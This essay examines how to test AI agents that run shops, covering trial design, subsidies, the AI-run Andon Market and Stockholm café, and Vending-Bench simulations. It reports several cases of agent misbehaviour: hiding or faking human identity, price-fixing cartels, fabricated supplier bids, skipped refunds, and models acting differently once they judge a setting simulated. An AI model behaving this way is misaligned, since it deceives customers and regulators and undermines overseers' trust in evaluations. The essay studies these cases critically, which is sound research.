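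I would build the fixed-rule shop first, since it is cheap and sets a minimum standard that an agent ought to meet. Software could reorder any popular item when a week's supply remained, charge cost plus 30%, and accept special orders only through a form, with payment in advance. These rules would not detect a craze for metal cubes, but they would prevent the shop from selling them at a loss, and the shop would probably have done better than Claudius in phase one.

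A human-run shop needs more thought, because a person can walk over and look in the fridge. *StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online shop for testing agents, gave its human participants the same tools as the agents, in the form of web pages and forms. This is the fairer way to compare judgement, but a company deciding whether to replace its shopkeeper would want to know how well a person does when they can check the shop in person and use their usual spreadsheet.

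*StoreBench* also illustrates how a human comparison can go wrong. Its 33 human results came from 11 people, one of whom supplied ten. The organisers assigned people as they became available and later favoured those who had done well. The uneven number of results per person seems to have made little difference to the average score, which was 0.708 per result and 0.724 per person. But in a trial of shops, each human-run shop should have its own shopkeeper, and the organisers should assign the posts at random before sales begin.

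### Drawing up the trial

The unit of randomisation is whatever the researchers assign by chance. Jabarian and Henkel could randomise individual applications, because one applicant's interviewer has little effect on another applicant's answers. A shop experiment has to randomise whole offices, because colleagues copy each other's discounts.

Offices differ enormously, so it helps to pair similar ones first. The organisers could match them on headcount, sales in the preceding weeks, whether the employer gives away drinks and whether it builds AI, then toss a coin within each pair to decide which office gets the agent. Two AI laboratories would make a reasonable pair, but if one were paired with an accountancy firm, any difference in results would mostly reflect the laboratory's engineers rather than the agent.

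Before any agent arrives, all the shops should run for some weeks under the same fixed rules, while the analysts compare the two future groups as if the trial had begun. Any large difference at this stage points to a bad draw or a fault in the records, such as a checkout that counts some sales twice. This check is called an A/A test, and *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports one on 100 websites, of which 98 passed. Tannenbaum runs the company whose sales agent won the trial that followed, so that trial's results need independent confirmation, but a shop trial could copy much of the design.

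Registration means filing the plan with a public registry before the results are in. Jabarian and Henkel listed their outcomes, tests, exclusions and a stopping rule in a plan dated 7 March 2025. They expected about 27,000 applications and received 70,884. They also wrote that they would collect three months of data, but gave dates only two months apart. Neither discrepancy discredits the trial, and readers know about them only because the plan was registered.

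Tannenbaum claims no such registration. Under the plan in his paper, the agent counts as no worse than human staff if its conversion rate, the share of customers who buy, is at most 10% below theirs, but the results section uses a limit of 7%. The agent meets both limits because the lower end of its confidence interval is only 5% below the human rate, but a reader can't tell when or why the limit changed.

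For a shop, the registered outcome should be weekly profit after goods, labour, model fees and refunds. The plan should also name subgroups in advance, such as busy and quiet offices, because anyone who searches enough subgroups afterwards will find one where the agent did well. The plan also needs a rule for emergencies. In Tannenbaum's trial, a limit on unauthorised discounts led to pauses totalling five days at two sites, both of which stayed in the analysis.

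The helpers should follow the same written rule and keep the same log in every shop. Otherwise they may quietly correct an agent's obvious slip but telephone a human shopkeeper about the same mistake. The log should also note whether anyone asked for the help. If the organisers can afford enough shops, they could randomly assign half of the agent-run ones a helper who checks every order and the other half a helper who acts only on request.

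Spillovers between offices are harder to prevent. Staff of one company share messaging channels across cities, so a trick that empties the cabinet in New York can reach London the same afternoon. A shared restocking crew also links the shops, because one agent's order for 3,000 rubber gloves would delay deliveries to the others. Recruiting separate companies, or at least putting all of one company's offices in the same group, would reduce the first problem, and giving each group its own restockers would reduce the second. Logging the date each trick first appears in each shop would show whether it had spread.

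### How many shops

Suppose weekly profit varies between shops with a standard deviation of $200, and the organisers want to detect an average difference of $100. These values are invented. The usual formula for the number of shops in each arm, meaning each group of the trial, is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 200² / 100²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The answer is 62.8, so with one week of data the trial needs 63 shops per arm, or 126 in all.

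McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, suggests a way to run experiments with fewer subjects by measuring each one several times at short intervals and averaging out the noise. Most experiments in economics measure each subject once before the treatment and once after. That suits test scores, which are fairly stable and precise, but business profits vary so much from week to week that one measurement is a poor guide to how a business is doing.

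Averaging profit over several weeks helps less when a shop's weekly profits are more strongly correlated with each other. If T is the number of weeks and ρ is the correlation between any two weeks, averaging multiplies the required number of shops by (1 + (T − 1)ρ) / T. For 12 weeks and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 6.5/12, or about 0.54, and the trial needs 35 shops per arm.

| Weeks per shop | Shops per arm, ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
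|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 4 | 26 | 40 | 54 |
| 12 | 17 | 35 | 52 |
| 52 | 14 | 32 | 51 |

Most of the benefit of running the shops longer comes in the early weeks. At a correlation of 0.5, running for a year instead of 12 weeks reduces the number of shops needed by three per arm. More weeks average out a shop's good and bad spells, but not the lasting differences in demand between offices.

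A baseline week is of limited use. If a shop's profits in different weeks have a correlation of 0.2, a trial that measures one week of profit with no baseline needs 63 shops. Subtracting profit in one week before the trial would raise that to 101, because the difference includes the noise of both weeks. Measuring two weeks during the trial with no baseline would need only 38. McKenzie argues that it can make sense to skip the baseline for outcomes this changeable. Researchers who have one should use it as a statistical adjustment instead of subtracting it, which in this example reduces the number of shops needed from 101 to 61. A World Bank blog post on his paper notes that the gain from this can be quite large.

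A long baseline can greatly reduce the number of shops needed, but only if profits in distant weeks remain correlated. With 12 weeks before the trial, 12 weeks during it and a correlation of 0.5 between any two weeks, the adjusted comparison needs only about six shops per arm. I would not trust that figure, because it assumes that January's profit predicts June's as well as it predicts February's. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring weeks and halves with each further week, the long baseline adds almost nothing and the trial needs 14 shops per arm. *McKenzie Told You to Add More Survey Rounds* (Lewis, 2026) summarises work by Burlig, Preonas and Woerman, who found that assuming a constant correlation leaves studies with many rounds of data too small. The organisers should use data from existing shops to estimate how the correlation changes over time before they decide how many shops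 to recruit.

Detecting a difference like the one in Kenya would take even more shops. If half the shops were in busy offices and half in quiet ones, the trial would need four times as many, or about 140 per arm at 12 weeks and a correlation of 0.5, to detect that an agent's effect is $100 larger in the busy offices.

Andon Labs had seven machines in August 2025. With the same invented values, a 12-week trial that split them into groups of three and four could reliably detect only a difference of about $315 a week or more. Over the whole trial, that is about $3,800, nearly twice what the company's average machine had sold since it opened.

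### Models that change and copies that don't

An AI model may be obsolete before researchers finish analyzing a trial of it, whereas a textile plant can keep its inventory in order for decades once its staff learn how. Alibaba's trial ended in August 2024, and the paper is from May 2026. Tannenbaum fixed the rival model for his trial in April 2026 and concedes that a later model could close the gap. Project Vend used three versions of Claude in 2025 alone.

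Using the same model for 12 weeks is easy enough if its developer keeps it available, but it is harder to produce a result that stays useful after newer models are released. One option is to keep the fixed-rule shops open permanently and introduce each new model into the agent-run shops on dates set in advance. Each model could then be compared with fixed-rule shops operating in the same weeks, rather than with results from a different season. Findings about procedures may also stay useful longer than findings about models, though a checklist that greatly helps a weak model may do little for a strong one.

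The other difficulty is that copies of one model share blind spots, as Claudius and Seymour Cash did, so the mistakes of 35 shops run by one model are less likely to cancel out in the average than those of 35 shops run by different people. If somebody publishes a message that persuades the agent to give away crisps, all 35 shops are vulnerable that week.

Even a slight resemblance between shops greatly reduces the information they provide. Suppose such shared shocks give any two agent-run shops a correlation of 0.05 in their average profit, beyond whatever affects every office. The 35 shops then provide about as much information as 13 independent ones, because 35 / (1 + 34 × 0.05) is roughly 13. Adding more shops barely helps, since even 1,000 would provide less information than 20 independent ones. The calculation that gave 35 shops per arm assumed no such correlation, so it is optimistic.

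How much this matters depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether this particular agent would make money in offices like its own can count each office as one observation, because the model's lasting quirks are part of what it would be buying. For the claim that language models in general make good shopkeepers, the sample is one model, no matter how many offices it serves. The same is true of the job interviews, where 40,103 applications went to a single AI interviewer. The broader claim would need several models from different companies, each running shops in several offices, because with one office per model, a good result could equally be due to the office.

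## How far a subsidised office shop resembles a business that must pay its way

Even a trial with 35 shops in each arm would give little evidence about whether an agent can support a business if somebody else paid the shops' bills. By late 2025 Claudius was making a profit in most weeks, but its shop was in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic's reports do not show that the shop paid for the space or for the people who restocked it. Costs that the sponsors bear and leave out of the shop's accounts are a subsidy. A shop on a street has to cover them from its sales. Andon Labs has had such a shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, since April 2026, and its finances are partly public.

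### What the office pays for

The shop's fridge stood in office space that Anthropic already rented. It took up little room, but a spot in a busy lunchroom is worth more than the rent on its floor area, and vending companies often give the building a share of their sales to get one. Anthropic has not reported that anyone collected the hourly fee for physical work, or that the shop paid for its use of Claude.

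The companies that ran the shop also protected it from legal risk. If the agents had signed the onion contract or hired the underpaid guard, any legal claim would have been against those companies, which have lawyers.

No rival could open a second cabinet in the lunchroom without Anthropic's permission. Claudius lost some sales to the free staff fridge, but it did not face a competitor that would respond to its actions by undercutting its best seller. The shop spent nothing on finding customers, because they already worked in the building and used Slack all day.

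Finally, the shop could not go bankrupt in practice. Under its instructions, Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, but the newsroom trial continued with a newer model when the agent's balance was more than $1,000 below zero. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this kind of arrangement a soft budget constraint. He was writing about state-owned firms that were less careful about their costs because they expected to be rescued. It is unclear whether a language model behaves the same way, but experimenters could test this cheaply in a simulation by telling some copies of the agent that a sponsor will cover their losses.

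Small sums are a good way to limit the damage from an untested agent, but they also keep the hardest decisions out of the test. An agent with $1,000 never has to decide whether to borrow money or cut somebody's hours. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* points out that running a whole store is a different undertaking from running the newsroom's machine.

### Twenty-four hours of labour

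Andon Labs' sales figures from August 2025 give a rough idea of how much work an office shop could pay for. The average machine had sold about $2,000 of goods by then. If the goods cost 70% of that, the gross profit was about $600 a machine. At $25 an hour, that would pay someone to look after the machine for a total of 24 hours over its whole life to that point.

Both the 30% margin and the wage are assumptions, since the company published neither. A 40% margin would pay for 32 hours, while a 30% margin and a cost of $35 an hour would pay for 17. The 30% margin may well be too high, because none of the agents had made a meaningful profit.

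If the average machine had been open for 12 weeks, 24 hours would come to two hours a week. Somebody would have to place the orders, unpack the parcels, fill the shelves and sort out refunds in that time, and no money would be left for the model's fees. Two hours a week might just be enough to run a cabinet of crisps and cola, but not a shop that sells engraved tungsten.

Charging the shop for all the time its sponsors spent on it would be unfair. Reading every chat in search of misbehaviour is research, and an ordinary owner would do much less of it. But an owner would still have to block an order for a Cybertruck, so time spent approving orders belongs in the shop's accounts.

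Many employers also lose money on food deliberately. A company that gives away cola might happily pay somebody for two hours' work a week to keep an amusing shop going, just as it might subsidise a canteen. That company should judge the shop by whether staff prefer it to better coffee for the same money.

### Who pays Andon Market's bills

By the spring of 2026, Andon Labs thought running vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models, according to its launch post, reprinted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It opened Andon Market as a harder test. The three-year lease costs $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total, so the $100,000 that the company gave its agent Luna could not cover the lease without good sales.

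The company also publishes the shop's finances on a website. Two German reports from September 2026 give slightly different figures, probably because the figures date from different days. One is *KI-Agentin Luna*, from the retail trade site etailment. The other is Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, which draws on a Spiegel Online article.

| | etailment | Schäfer |
|---|---|---|
| Left of the $100,000 | A little over $60,000 | Just under $62,000 |
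| Sales since opening | About $20,000 | About $25,000, from 800 products |
| Fees for running the model | About $20,000 | About $26,000 |

Neither report states whether rent, wages and model fees come out of the balance, but there are some clues. etailment says that Andon Labs owes the model fees to Anthropic, and SFist reports that Andon Labs pays the staff. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that people at the company handle the pay when Luna cancels a shift.

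On Schäfer's figures, Luna had spent about $63,000 by September if the takings went back into the budget. Five months' rent is $37,500. Andon Market's website lists 56 opening hours a week, and staffing the counter with one person for 22 weeks would cost $30,800 at an assumed $25 an hour. With model fees of $26,000, the three bills total $94,300, so the balance cannot have paid all of them. Rent plus either of the others would have left nothing for stock, furniture or the mural. Wages and model fees together would have left $6,200, which is very little for a shop that had to buy its opening stock. Most likely, the balance pays the rent at most, and Andon Labs covers the wages and the model.

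The next table covers the first five months and includes everything a retailer would have to count. It assumes that Luna keeps 40% of each sale after paying for the goods.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | $25,000 |
| Gross profit at an assumed 40% | $10,000 |
| Rent | −$37,500 |
| Wages, one person at an assumed $25 an hour | −$30,800 |
| Model fees | −$26,000 |
| Result | −$84,300 |

Andon Market lost about $17,000 a month after all its bills were counted. If its accounts had stopped at gross profit, as an office shop's accounts may do, the same agent, Luna, making the same decisions with the same customers, would have made $10,000, and the shop would count as a modest success. This difference is the main reason to be careful with the profitable weeks in Anthropic's offices.

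The $26,000 in model fees would have paid a person $25 an hour for 47 hours a week, and that person could also have served customers. This matters because a cheap manager is supposed to be the attraction of an AI-run shop. Luna is instructed to work around the clock, so a less busy agent or a cheaper model would cost less. But even with a free model, the shop would have needed nearly seven times its sales to cover rent and one wage.

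### A shop that sells five things a day

The shop sold eight hundred products in five months, or about five a day, at an average of $31 each. That brought in less than $170 a day, and Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna told reporters in April that it could turn a profit within three months. The founders rightly thought this unlikely.

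Some of Luna's decisions must have made things worse. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) names one in its title, and Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* reports a surplus of toilet seat covers and a lack of window displays. Luna also wanted no price labels, so that customers would have to phone it to ask what a candle cost, but the staff ignored this and labelled the goods. Schäfer reports that by September Luna still had not obtained a permit for the shop's sign and awning.

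Axel Backlund, one of the founders, told Observer that Luna had done well at setting prices. Luna was selling *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for $48, with the regular price of $25 still visible on a label underneath. One book isn't enough to judge its pricing, but Luna buys much of its stock from Amazon, and customers can do the same on their phones while in the shop.

We don't know how a human manager would have done with the same lease. New boutiques often lose money for months, and $7,500 is a lot of rent for a shop selling candles and books about AI. The founders said from the start that they didn't expect the business to make much money. The loss is therefore good evidence that Luna didn't find a way to make the shop profitable, but it gives little reason to think a competent person would have.

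A normal owner might be thinking about closing by now. Luna's balance fell by about $7,600 a month, so the remaining $62,000 would last roughly eight months at that rate, or longer if the early spending included one-off costs. The lease runs until about 2029, and Backlund hopes to keep Luna in the shop for the full term and try new models as they come out. That plan is sensible for an experiment, and it means the shop can lose money for years without closing.

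### A lenient boss

Luna's staff are the first people in these pilots to depend on a workplace that an agent manages. Andon Labs has protected them well. It employs them itself on guaranteed pay, and it runs a guardrail system that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

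Luna was less careful in hiring. It held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off, and did not always mention that it was an AI. It told an Andon Labs employee that disclosing this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant remarked on the missing picture, Luna admitted that it was an AI and had no face. Most reports count two full-time workers, but Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) counts three workers, including a part-timer interviewed for the article. Luna then forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, and one of the workers came in at short notice.

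People contributed a lot to the dismissal in August 2026. Luna had forgotten its attendance policy, and Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its policies and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways and said that a conversation would be the best way to break the news. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. News Anyway quotes Lukas Petersson, the other founder, as saying that the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical.

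Luna had taken some action before that. Stan mentions warnings and extra training over several months. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that when the worker announced a trip to buy snacks with nobody else there to mind the shop, Luna wrote "STOP". On an earlier occasion the worker had gone anyway. Afterwards Luna recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview appointment.

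The dismissal didn't make Luna stricter with the other employees. In July, an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". By then Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, a newer model than the one it used when the shop opened, so the leniency continued after at least one upgrade. Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning, according to etailment.

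The part-timer told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. Luna can watch the staff through security cameras, and it changed the employee handbook after it saw somebody using a phone during a quiet spell, according to Moneywise. Andon Labs has had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the staff themselves paid attention to it. An SFist headline from April accused Luna of paying female employees less. If that is true, Andon Labs is legally responsible as their employer.

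Luna's generosity to its staff may be partly due to the subsidy, so it doesn't show that AI managers are kind. If Andon Labs pays the wages, as it seems to, an hour of lateness costs Luna's budget only the lost sales, about two-thirds of one product. An owner with the same takings who also had to pay the wages would be under much more pressure to cut hours. Petersson says that more ruthless models earned more in his company's tests, and he worries that developers are training models in that direction. Nobody has yet seen how an agent treats its staff when the shop's survival depends on what it pays them.

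### Coffee, eggs and publicity in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened a little later, with two baristas and an agent called Mona. Backlund told Observer that the café sold 10,000 Swedish kronor (about $1,068) of food and drink in its first week. The company later announced sales of 44,000 kronor (about $4,700), according to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*. That is less than one month's rent at Andon Market.

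Sales were probably highest in the early weeks. If the average customer spent 60 kronor, the café made about 24 sales a day in its first week. Tuutti reported that by the autumn it was making fewer than ten on most days. Most likely, people came once to see a café run by an AI and then went back to their usual one, although the season and the menu may have contributed.

Publicity also brought in trade that an ordinary café would not get. One person offered to pay in advance for 300 coffees to give away. At an assumed 40 kronor a cup, the order would have been worth 12,000 kronor, more than the café's total sales in its first week. Mona hosted events for other AI agents, accepted promotional offers, and ran one event at a loss for the exposure. The earnings of a café that gets much of its income this way are a poor guide to what the hundredth AI-run café would earn without press coverage.

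The San Francisco shop has the same problem. According to its home page, it has been on the front page of The New York Times. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that some customers had made a special trip because of the experiment, and that one was keen to test the system and tried to negotiate. As strangers spending their own money, they are closer to ordinary shoppers than Anthropic's employees are, but they still aren't quite ordinary. Publicity gives the shop a good part of the advantage that an office shop gets from its captive customers.

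Mona's ordering was as odd as Luna's. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), citing Andon Labs' own account, notes that Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, because the fresh ones kept spoiling. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", so even the waste became part of the attraction.

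In a worse episode, Mona pretended to be an Andon Labs employee when applying for an alcohol licence, because it believed officials would give priority to a human. Claudius ran an office shop and never had to apply for a licence, so it had no occasion for this kind of deception.

### Which office findings recurred

Forgetting recurred in both public shops. Luna forgot a policy and Mona lost track of its own orders, as Claudius had with promises to customers. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, so the fault isn't specific to Claude. But Andon Labs built the scaffolding for all three agents, and a weakness in how they store and search their notes would affect all three. Another company's shop, with a different memory system, would be a much better test of whether agents in general forget like this.

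Poor ordering also recurred, and it cost more. People in the office had asked for most of the strange goods that Claudius bought, but nobody asked Luna for so many candles. Guessing what strangers want is harder than taking requests on Slack, which suggests that the office shop made ordering look easier than it is.

The agents also still relied on people for help. In the office, people stopped silly purchases. At the street shop, Andon Labs helped with the lease and permits, and the staff put up price labels against Luna's instructions. Employees with common sense are a kind of scaffolding that no report lists, and a less confident employee would have left the labels off.

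Invented facts also appeared again. In a telephone interview with NBC, Luna explained why a particular brand of tea suited the shop, which then sold no tea. Minutes later it emailed to say, "I don't know why I said that." By September, local makers were selling tea there.

The giveaways that nearly ruined Claudius do not appear in accounts of Andon Market. If anything, Luna charges too much. A shopper with a telephone handset and an attendant standing nearby has less chance to wear an agent down over 140 messages, and can't read in a shared channel how the last customer got a discount. Newer models may also be harder to fool. Nor has anyone reported that Luna or Mona sincerely believed it was a person, which is different from hiding that it was an AI. But Andon Labs and visiting reporters chose what to publish about the new shops, and neither has counted the attempts to cheat, so it is too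 early to say these problems have gone away.

### What an office shop's results can support

The subsidies barely distort a comparison between two setups in the same office, because both setups receive them. If one agent earns $50 a week more than another from the same fridge, the free floor space can't explain the difference. The comparison can mislead when one setup uses more of a subsidised resource. A chief-executive agent that raised gross profit by $20 a week but used $40 a week in model fees would look useful in the shop's accounts, because they leave out the fees, but it would lose $20 a week overall.

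Claims about a business are harder to support. The table assumes a carefully run office shop, with records of the sort described earlier.

| Claim | Can an office shop support it? |
|---|---|
| The agent can keep goods in stock and sell them above cost for months | Yes, for shops with similar help |
| A persistent customer can talk the agent into a loss | Yes, and one clear case is enough |
| One setup earns more than another | Yes, if the accounts include the resources that each uses |
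| The agent costs less than a human manager | Only if somebody counts model fees and the helpers' hours |
| The agent can attract customers away from competitors | No |
| The agent can choose a location and a product line that will cover rent | No |
| The agent treats employees fairly and legally | No, since it has none |

Andon Market can in principle test the last three, and its results so far on the first two of these are discouraging. But the evidence comes from only one shop, which is on an expensive street and has had a great deal of free advertising.

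### Experiment or publicity

Andon Labs responds to criticism of the losses by saying that profit was never the aim. Backlund told Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) that the company wants to understand how models behave in situations it expects to become common. The founders have written that they have no plans for a chain of AI-run stores. On this view, an exploding egg counts as a research finding, and the loss of about $40,000 from the budget is a modest research expense.

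Barmann describes Andon Market as a shop with no clear purpose beyond marketing the company behind it, and admits that he is helping by writing about it. He concedes, though, that it could be a preview of how real businesses will operate. The company gives his suspicion some support on its Y Combinator recruitment page, where it promises to "iteratively launch and scale autonomous organizations". A firm with that ambition benefits from a famous shop whether or not the shop makes money. Backlund also told Observer that a focus on failures hides how capable the agents are, "and that's what we want to show". That aim may bias the company's assessment of how capable they are.

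The shop's website also carries a reply to the charge, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written under Luna's name. Luna is responding to someone on the forum Hacker News who had asked for logs that separate human decisions from the agent's. It writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and refers problems such as broken tools to "the Board". It gives examples, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, but these aren't logs. Luna's own account is also weak evidence of its independence, because it has previously explained why it chose a tea that it didn't stock.

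The objection about design seems stronger than the one about publicity, since plenty of good research is also good advertising. A single shop with no comparison can still reveal unexpected behaviour, as Andon Market has. But its agent, Luna, has orders to make a profit, while a member of staff told Axios, "We're not pushing sales". When sales are poor, nobody can tell whether Luna managed badly or its staff understood that selling was not really the point. A company that dismisses losses because profit isn't the aim can't then present a profitable month as evidence of what its agents can do.

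The founders could answer most of this criticism by saying which result they do care about. Backlund and Petersson write that they want to measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold. A reasonable first measure would be how often people had to step in each week, and what would have happened if they hadn't. The screen in the shop already displays sales, and it could presumably show the weekly number of interventions too.

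## What a real shop can measure that a simulation cannot

If an office shop reveals little about whether an agent could cover its own costs, an experimenter might do better to simulate the whole business. Andon Labs did this before Claudius sold anything, and has kept improving its simulation alongside the real shops. A simulated shop can't lose real money or upset real customers, and experimenters can restart it whenever they like. To justify running a real shop, a pilot therefore has to measure something the simulation can't.

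### Vending-Bench and its successors

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine to fill, and charged it $2 a day. The agent found wholesalers with a real search engine and wrote to them, but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the replies, using information about the real firms from the web. A second agent with its own tools stood in for the person who stocks the machine and collects the cash.

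A formula simulated the shoppers. For each product, GPT-4o set a normal price, the daily sales at that price, and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. For example, if six cans normally sell each day at $2 and the elasticity is 1.5, raising the price by 20%, to $2.40, cuts sales by 30%, to about four cans. The program then adjusted sales for the weather, the date and the variety on offer, and added random noise.

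Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, but it ended its worst run with $476, less than it started with. The one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours.

| | Vending-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is new | Suppliers, deliveries and shoppers | Dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries, refund requests | Rival agents, each with its own machine |
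| Length of a run | 2,000 messages, up to 222 simulated days | One simulated year | One simulated year |
| Runs per model | 5 | 5 | Not stated |
| Score | Cash plus unsold stock | Final bank balance | Each agent's own balance |

The description of the second version comes from Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* and an unofficial summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, which gives the length of a run as 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

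In mid-2026, Petersson's conference talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third. Claude Opus 5 then set a record, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), published on 3 August. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 averaged a final balance of $11,182 in a contest against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Rivals' prices affect the balance in such a contest, so it isn't comparable with scores from agents that ran alone. The 2025 scores aren't comparable with the solo scores either, because the 2025 runs were shorter and counted stock.

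### The same eight points

| Point | Simulation | Office shop |
|---|---|---|
| Customer requests | Few kinds, all chosen by the designers | Anything a person can type |
| Physical errors | Only those the designers add | Miscounts, mould, unrecorded cans |
| Delays | Set by the program | Set by suppliers and busy helpers |
| Social ties | None in the shoppers' formula | Colleagues swap tricks and jokes |
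| Law | The agent can break it harmlessly | It applies, so people intervene |
| Repeatability | Several runs from the same start | One history |
| Accounting | Exact | Depends on records and on who pays |
| Control of conditions | One setting can change alone | Several things usually change together |

Several of the real shop's advantages look smaller once its events have been recorded, because a simulation can then imitate them. For example, an engineer asked Claudius for a fixed-price contract for onions. A language model playing a customer could have made the same request, and the designers could have generated thousands of other strange requests, but they would still have had to guess how often people make them. Similarly, after an employee reported that people were taking goods from the fridge without paying, a designer could write a program that removes 2% of the stock and leaves the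 agent's records unchanged. But the 2% would be a guess, because Anthropic and Andon Labs have published no stock counts to base it on.

The simulation showed how agents mishandle delays before the real shops did. Backlund and Petersson found that agents usually failed by assuming an order had arrived as soon as its delivery date came. They tried to stock the machine too early, got an error and treated it as a disaster. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money when the goods had already arrived. It shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second, and eventually threatened "total nuclear legal intervention". Months later, a chief-executive agent in a real office responded to a delay over refunds by talking of a nuclear payment apocalypse. One resemblance doesn't prove much, but anyone who had read the simulation's logs had reason to expect such a reaction.

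Social ties would be harder to simulate. One employee persuaded Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for the same name. Designers could give simulated customers a shared channel where they could plan something similar. But real colleagues have also known each other for years, and they know which of them is joking. A designer could invent that history, but would have little idea whether it resembled that of any actual office.

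A simulation is clearly better for studying lawbreaking, because somebody has to stop a real agent that is about to do something illegal, and then nobody learns what it would have done next. Andon Labs reports in its post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Repeating that experiment with real shops would expose the company to serious legal risk.

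Repeatability matters because a single run can put the weaker model ahead, and a real shop gives only one run. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had five models each run a simulated network of 20 vending machines three times, for 180 days each time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished with about 103,000 yuan on average and Kimi K3 with about 92,000. But Kimi's results varied so much that, if both models' results follow a bell curve, one run of each would put Kimi ahead about 40% of the time.

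A simulation can also measure how much income an agent misses through poor pricing. Nobody could know this about a real lunchroom shop, because nobody knows what the people who walked past would have paid. Shi and colleagues wrote their simulation's demand formula, so they could estimate what the agents would have earned with better prices. GPT-6.1 Sol made the most money, about 309,000 yuan, but could have earned an estimated 30 yuan more per machine per day.

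In simulation, Backlund and Petersson could change GPT-4o mini's daily fee and keep everything else the same. At $5 a day, every run ended within 100 days. With no fee, sales didn't rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. At the real café in Stockholm, Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5 in 2026. Results seemed to improve, but Petersson conceded that only Gemini had had to deal with the launch publicity.

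### What the designers cannot look up

A real shop is useful partly because it produces events that a simulation's designers didn't think of. Anthropic gave this as a reason for Project Vend, writing that simulations "only get you so far" and that the shop had exposed it to a great variety of unexpected situations. This is a good reason to open a first shop but a weaker reason to open a tenth, because designers can add each surprise to the simulation once somebody reports it.

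How people's behavior changes over time is harder to learn from a simulation. Anthropic's staff tired of pressing Claudius for deals after some months. A programmer could make simulated customers lose interest too, say by reducing their haggling by 10% a month. The software could then calculate the effect on profit, but the 10% would still be a guess. If real staff had kept haggling for two years, the simulation would not have revealed the mistake.

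Customers' reactions to unpaid refunds are also hard to simulate. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 set its record while ignoring refunds, fabricating supplier bids and breaking truces. In a real office, people would complain about an unpaid refund the same day, and some would stop buying. Whether the lost sales would cost more than the refunds depends on the customers. A simulation designer who hasn't measured their reaction has to assume one, and that assumption may determine which model wins.

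Language models could play the customers, reacting based on what they had learned about people from text. Petersson calls it "pretty much impossible" to mimic real customers completely. That is probably true, but many questions don't require it. A simulation that gets weekly demand for cola roughly right is good enough to test whether an agent reorders in time.

### Agents that know the customers are fake

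In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), Andon Labs wrote that Opus 4.8 "is often aware that it is in a simulation". When it thinks its actions don't affect real people, it can use this to justify price fixing. According to Petersson, Fable 5 similarly reasoned that it could skip a customer's refund for a defective item because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt.

Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the Opus 5 test knew they were in a simulation. They may therefore have behaved worse than they would in a real shop, just as people rob banks in video games and behave well afterwards. Andon Labs' co-founder doubted the comparison, because it is less clear that models reliably keep the simulated and the real apart. The bias could also go the other way, since an agent that suspects an examiner is reading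 might be more honest in the test than it would be at work.

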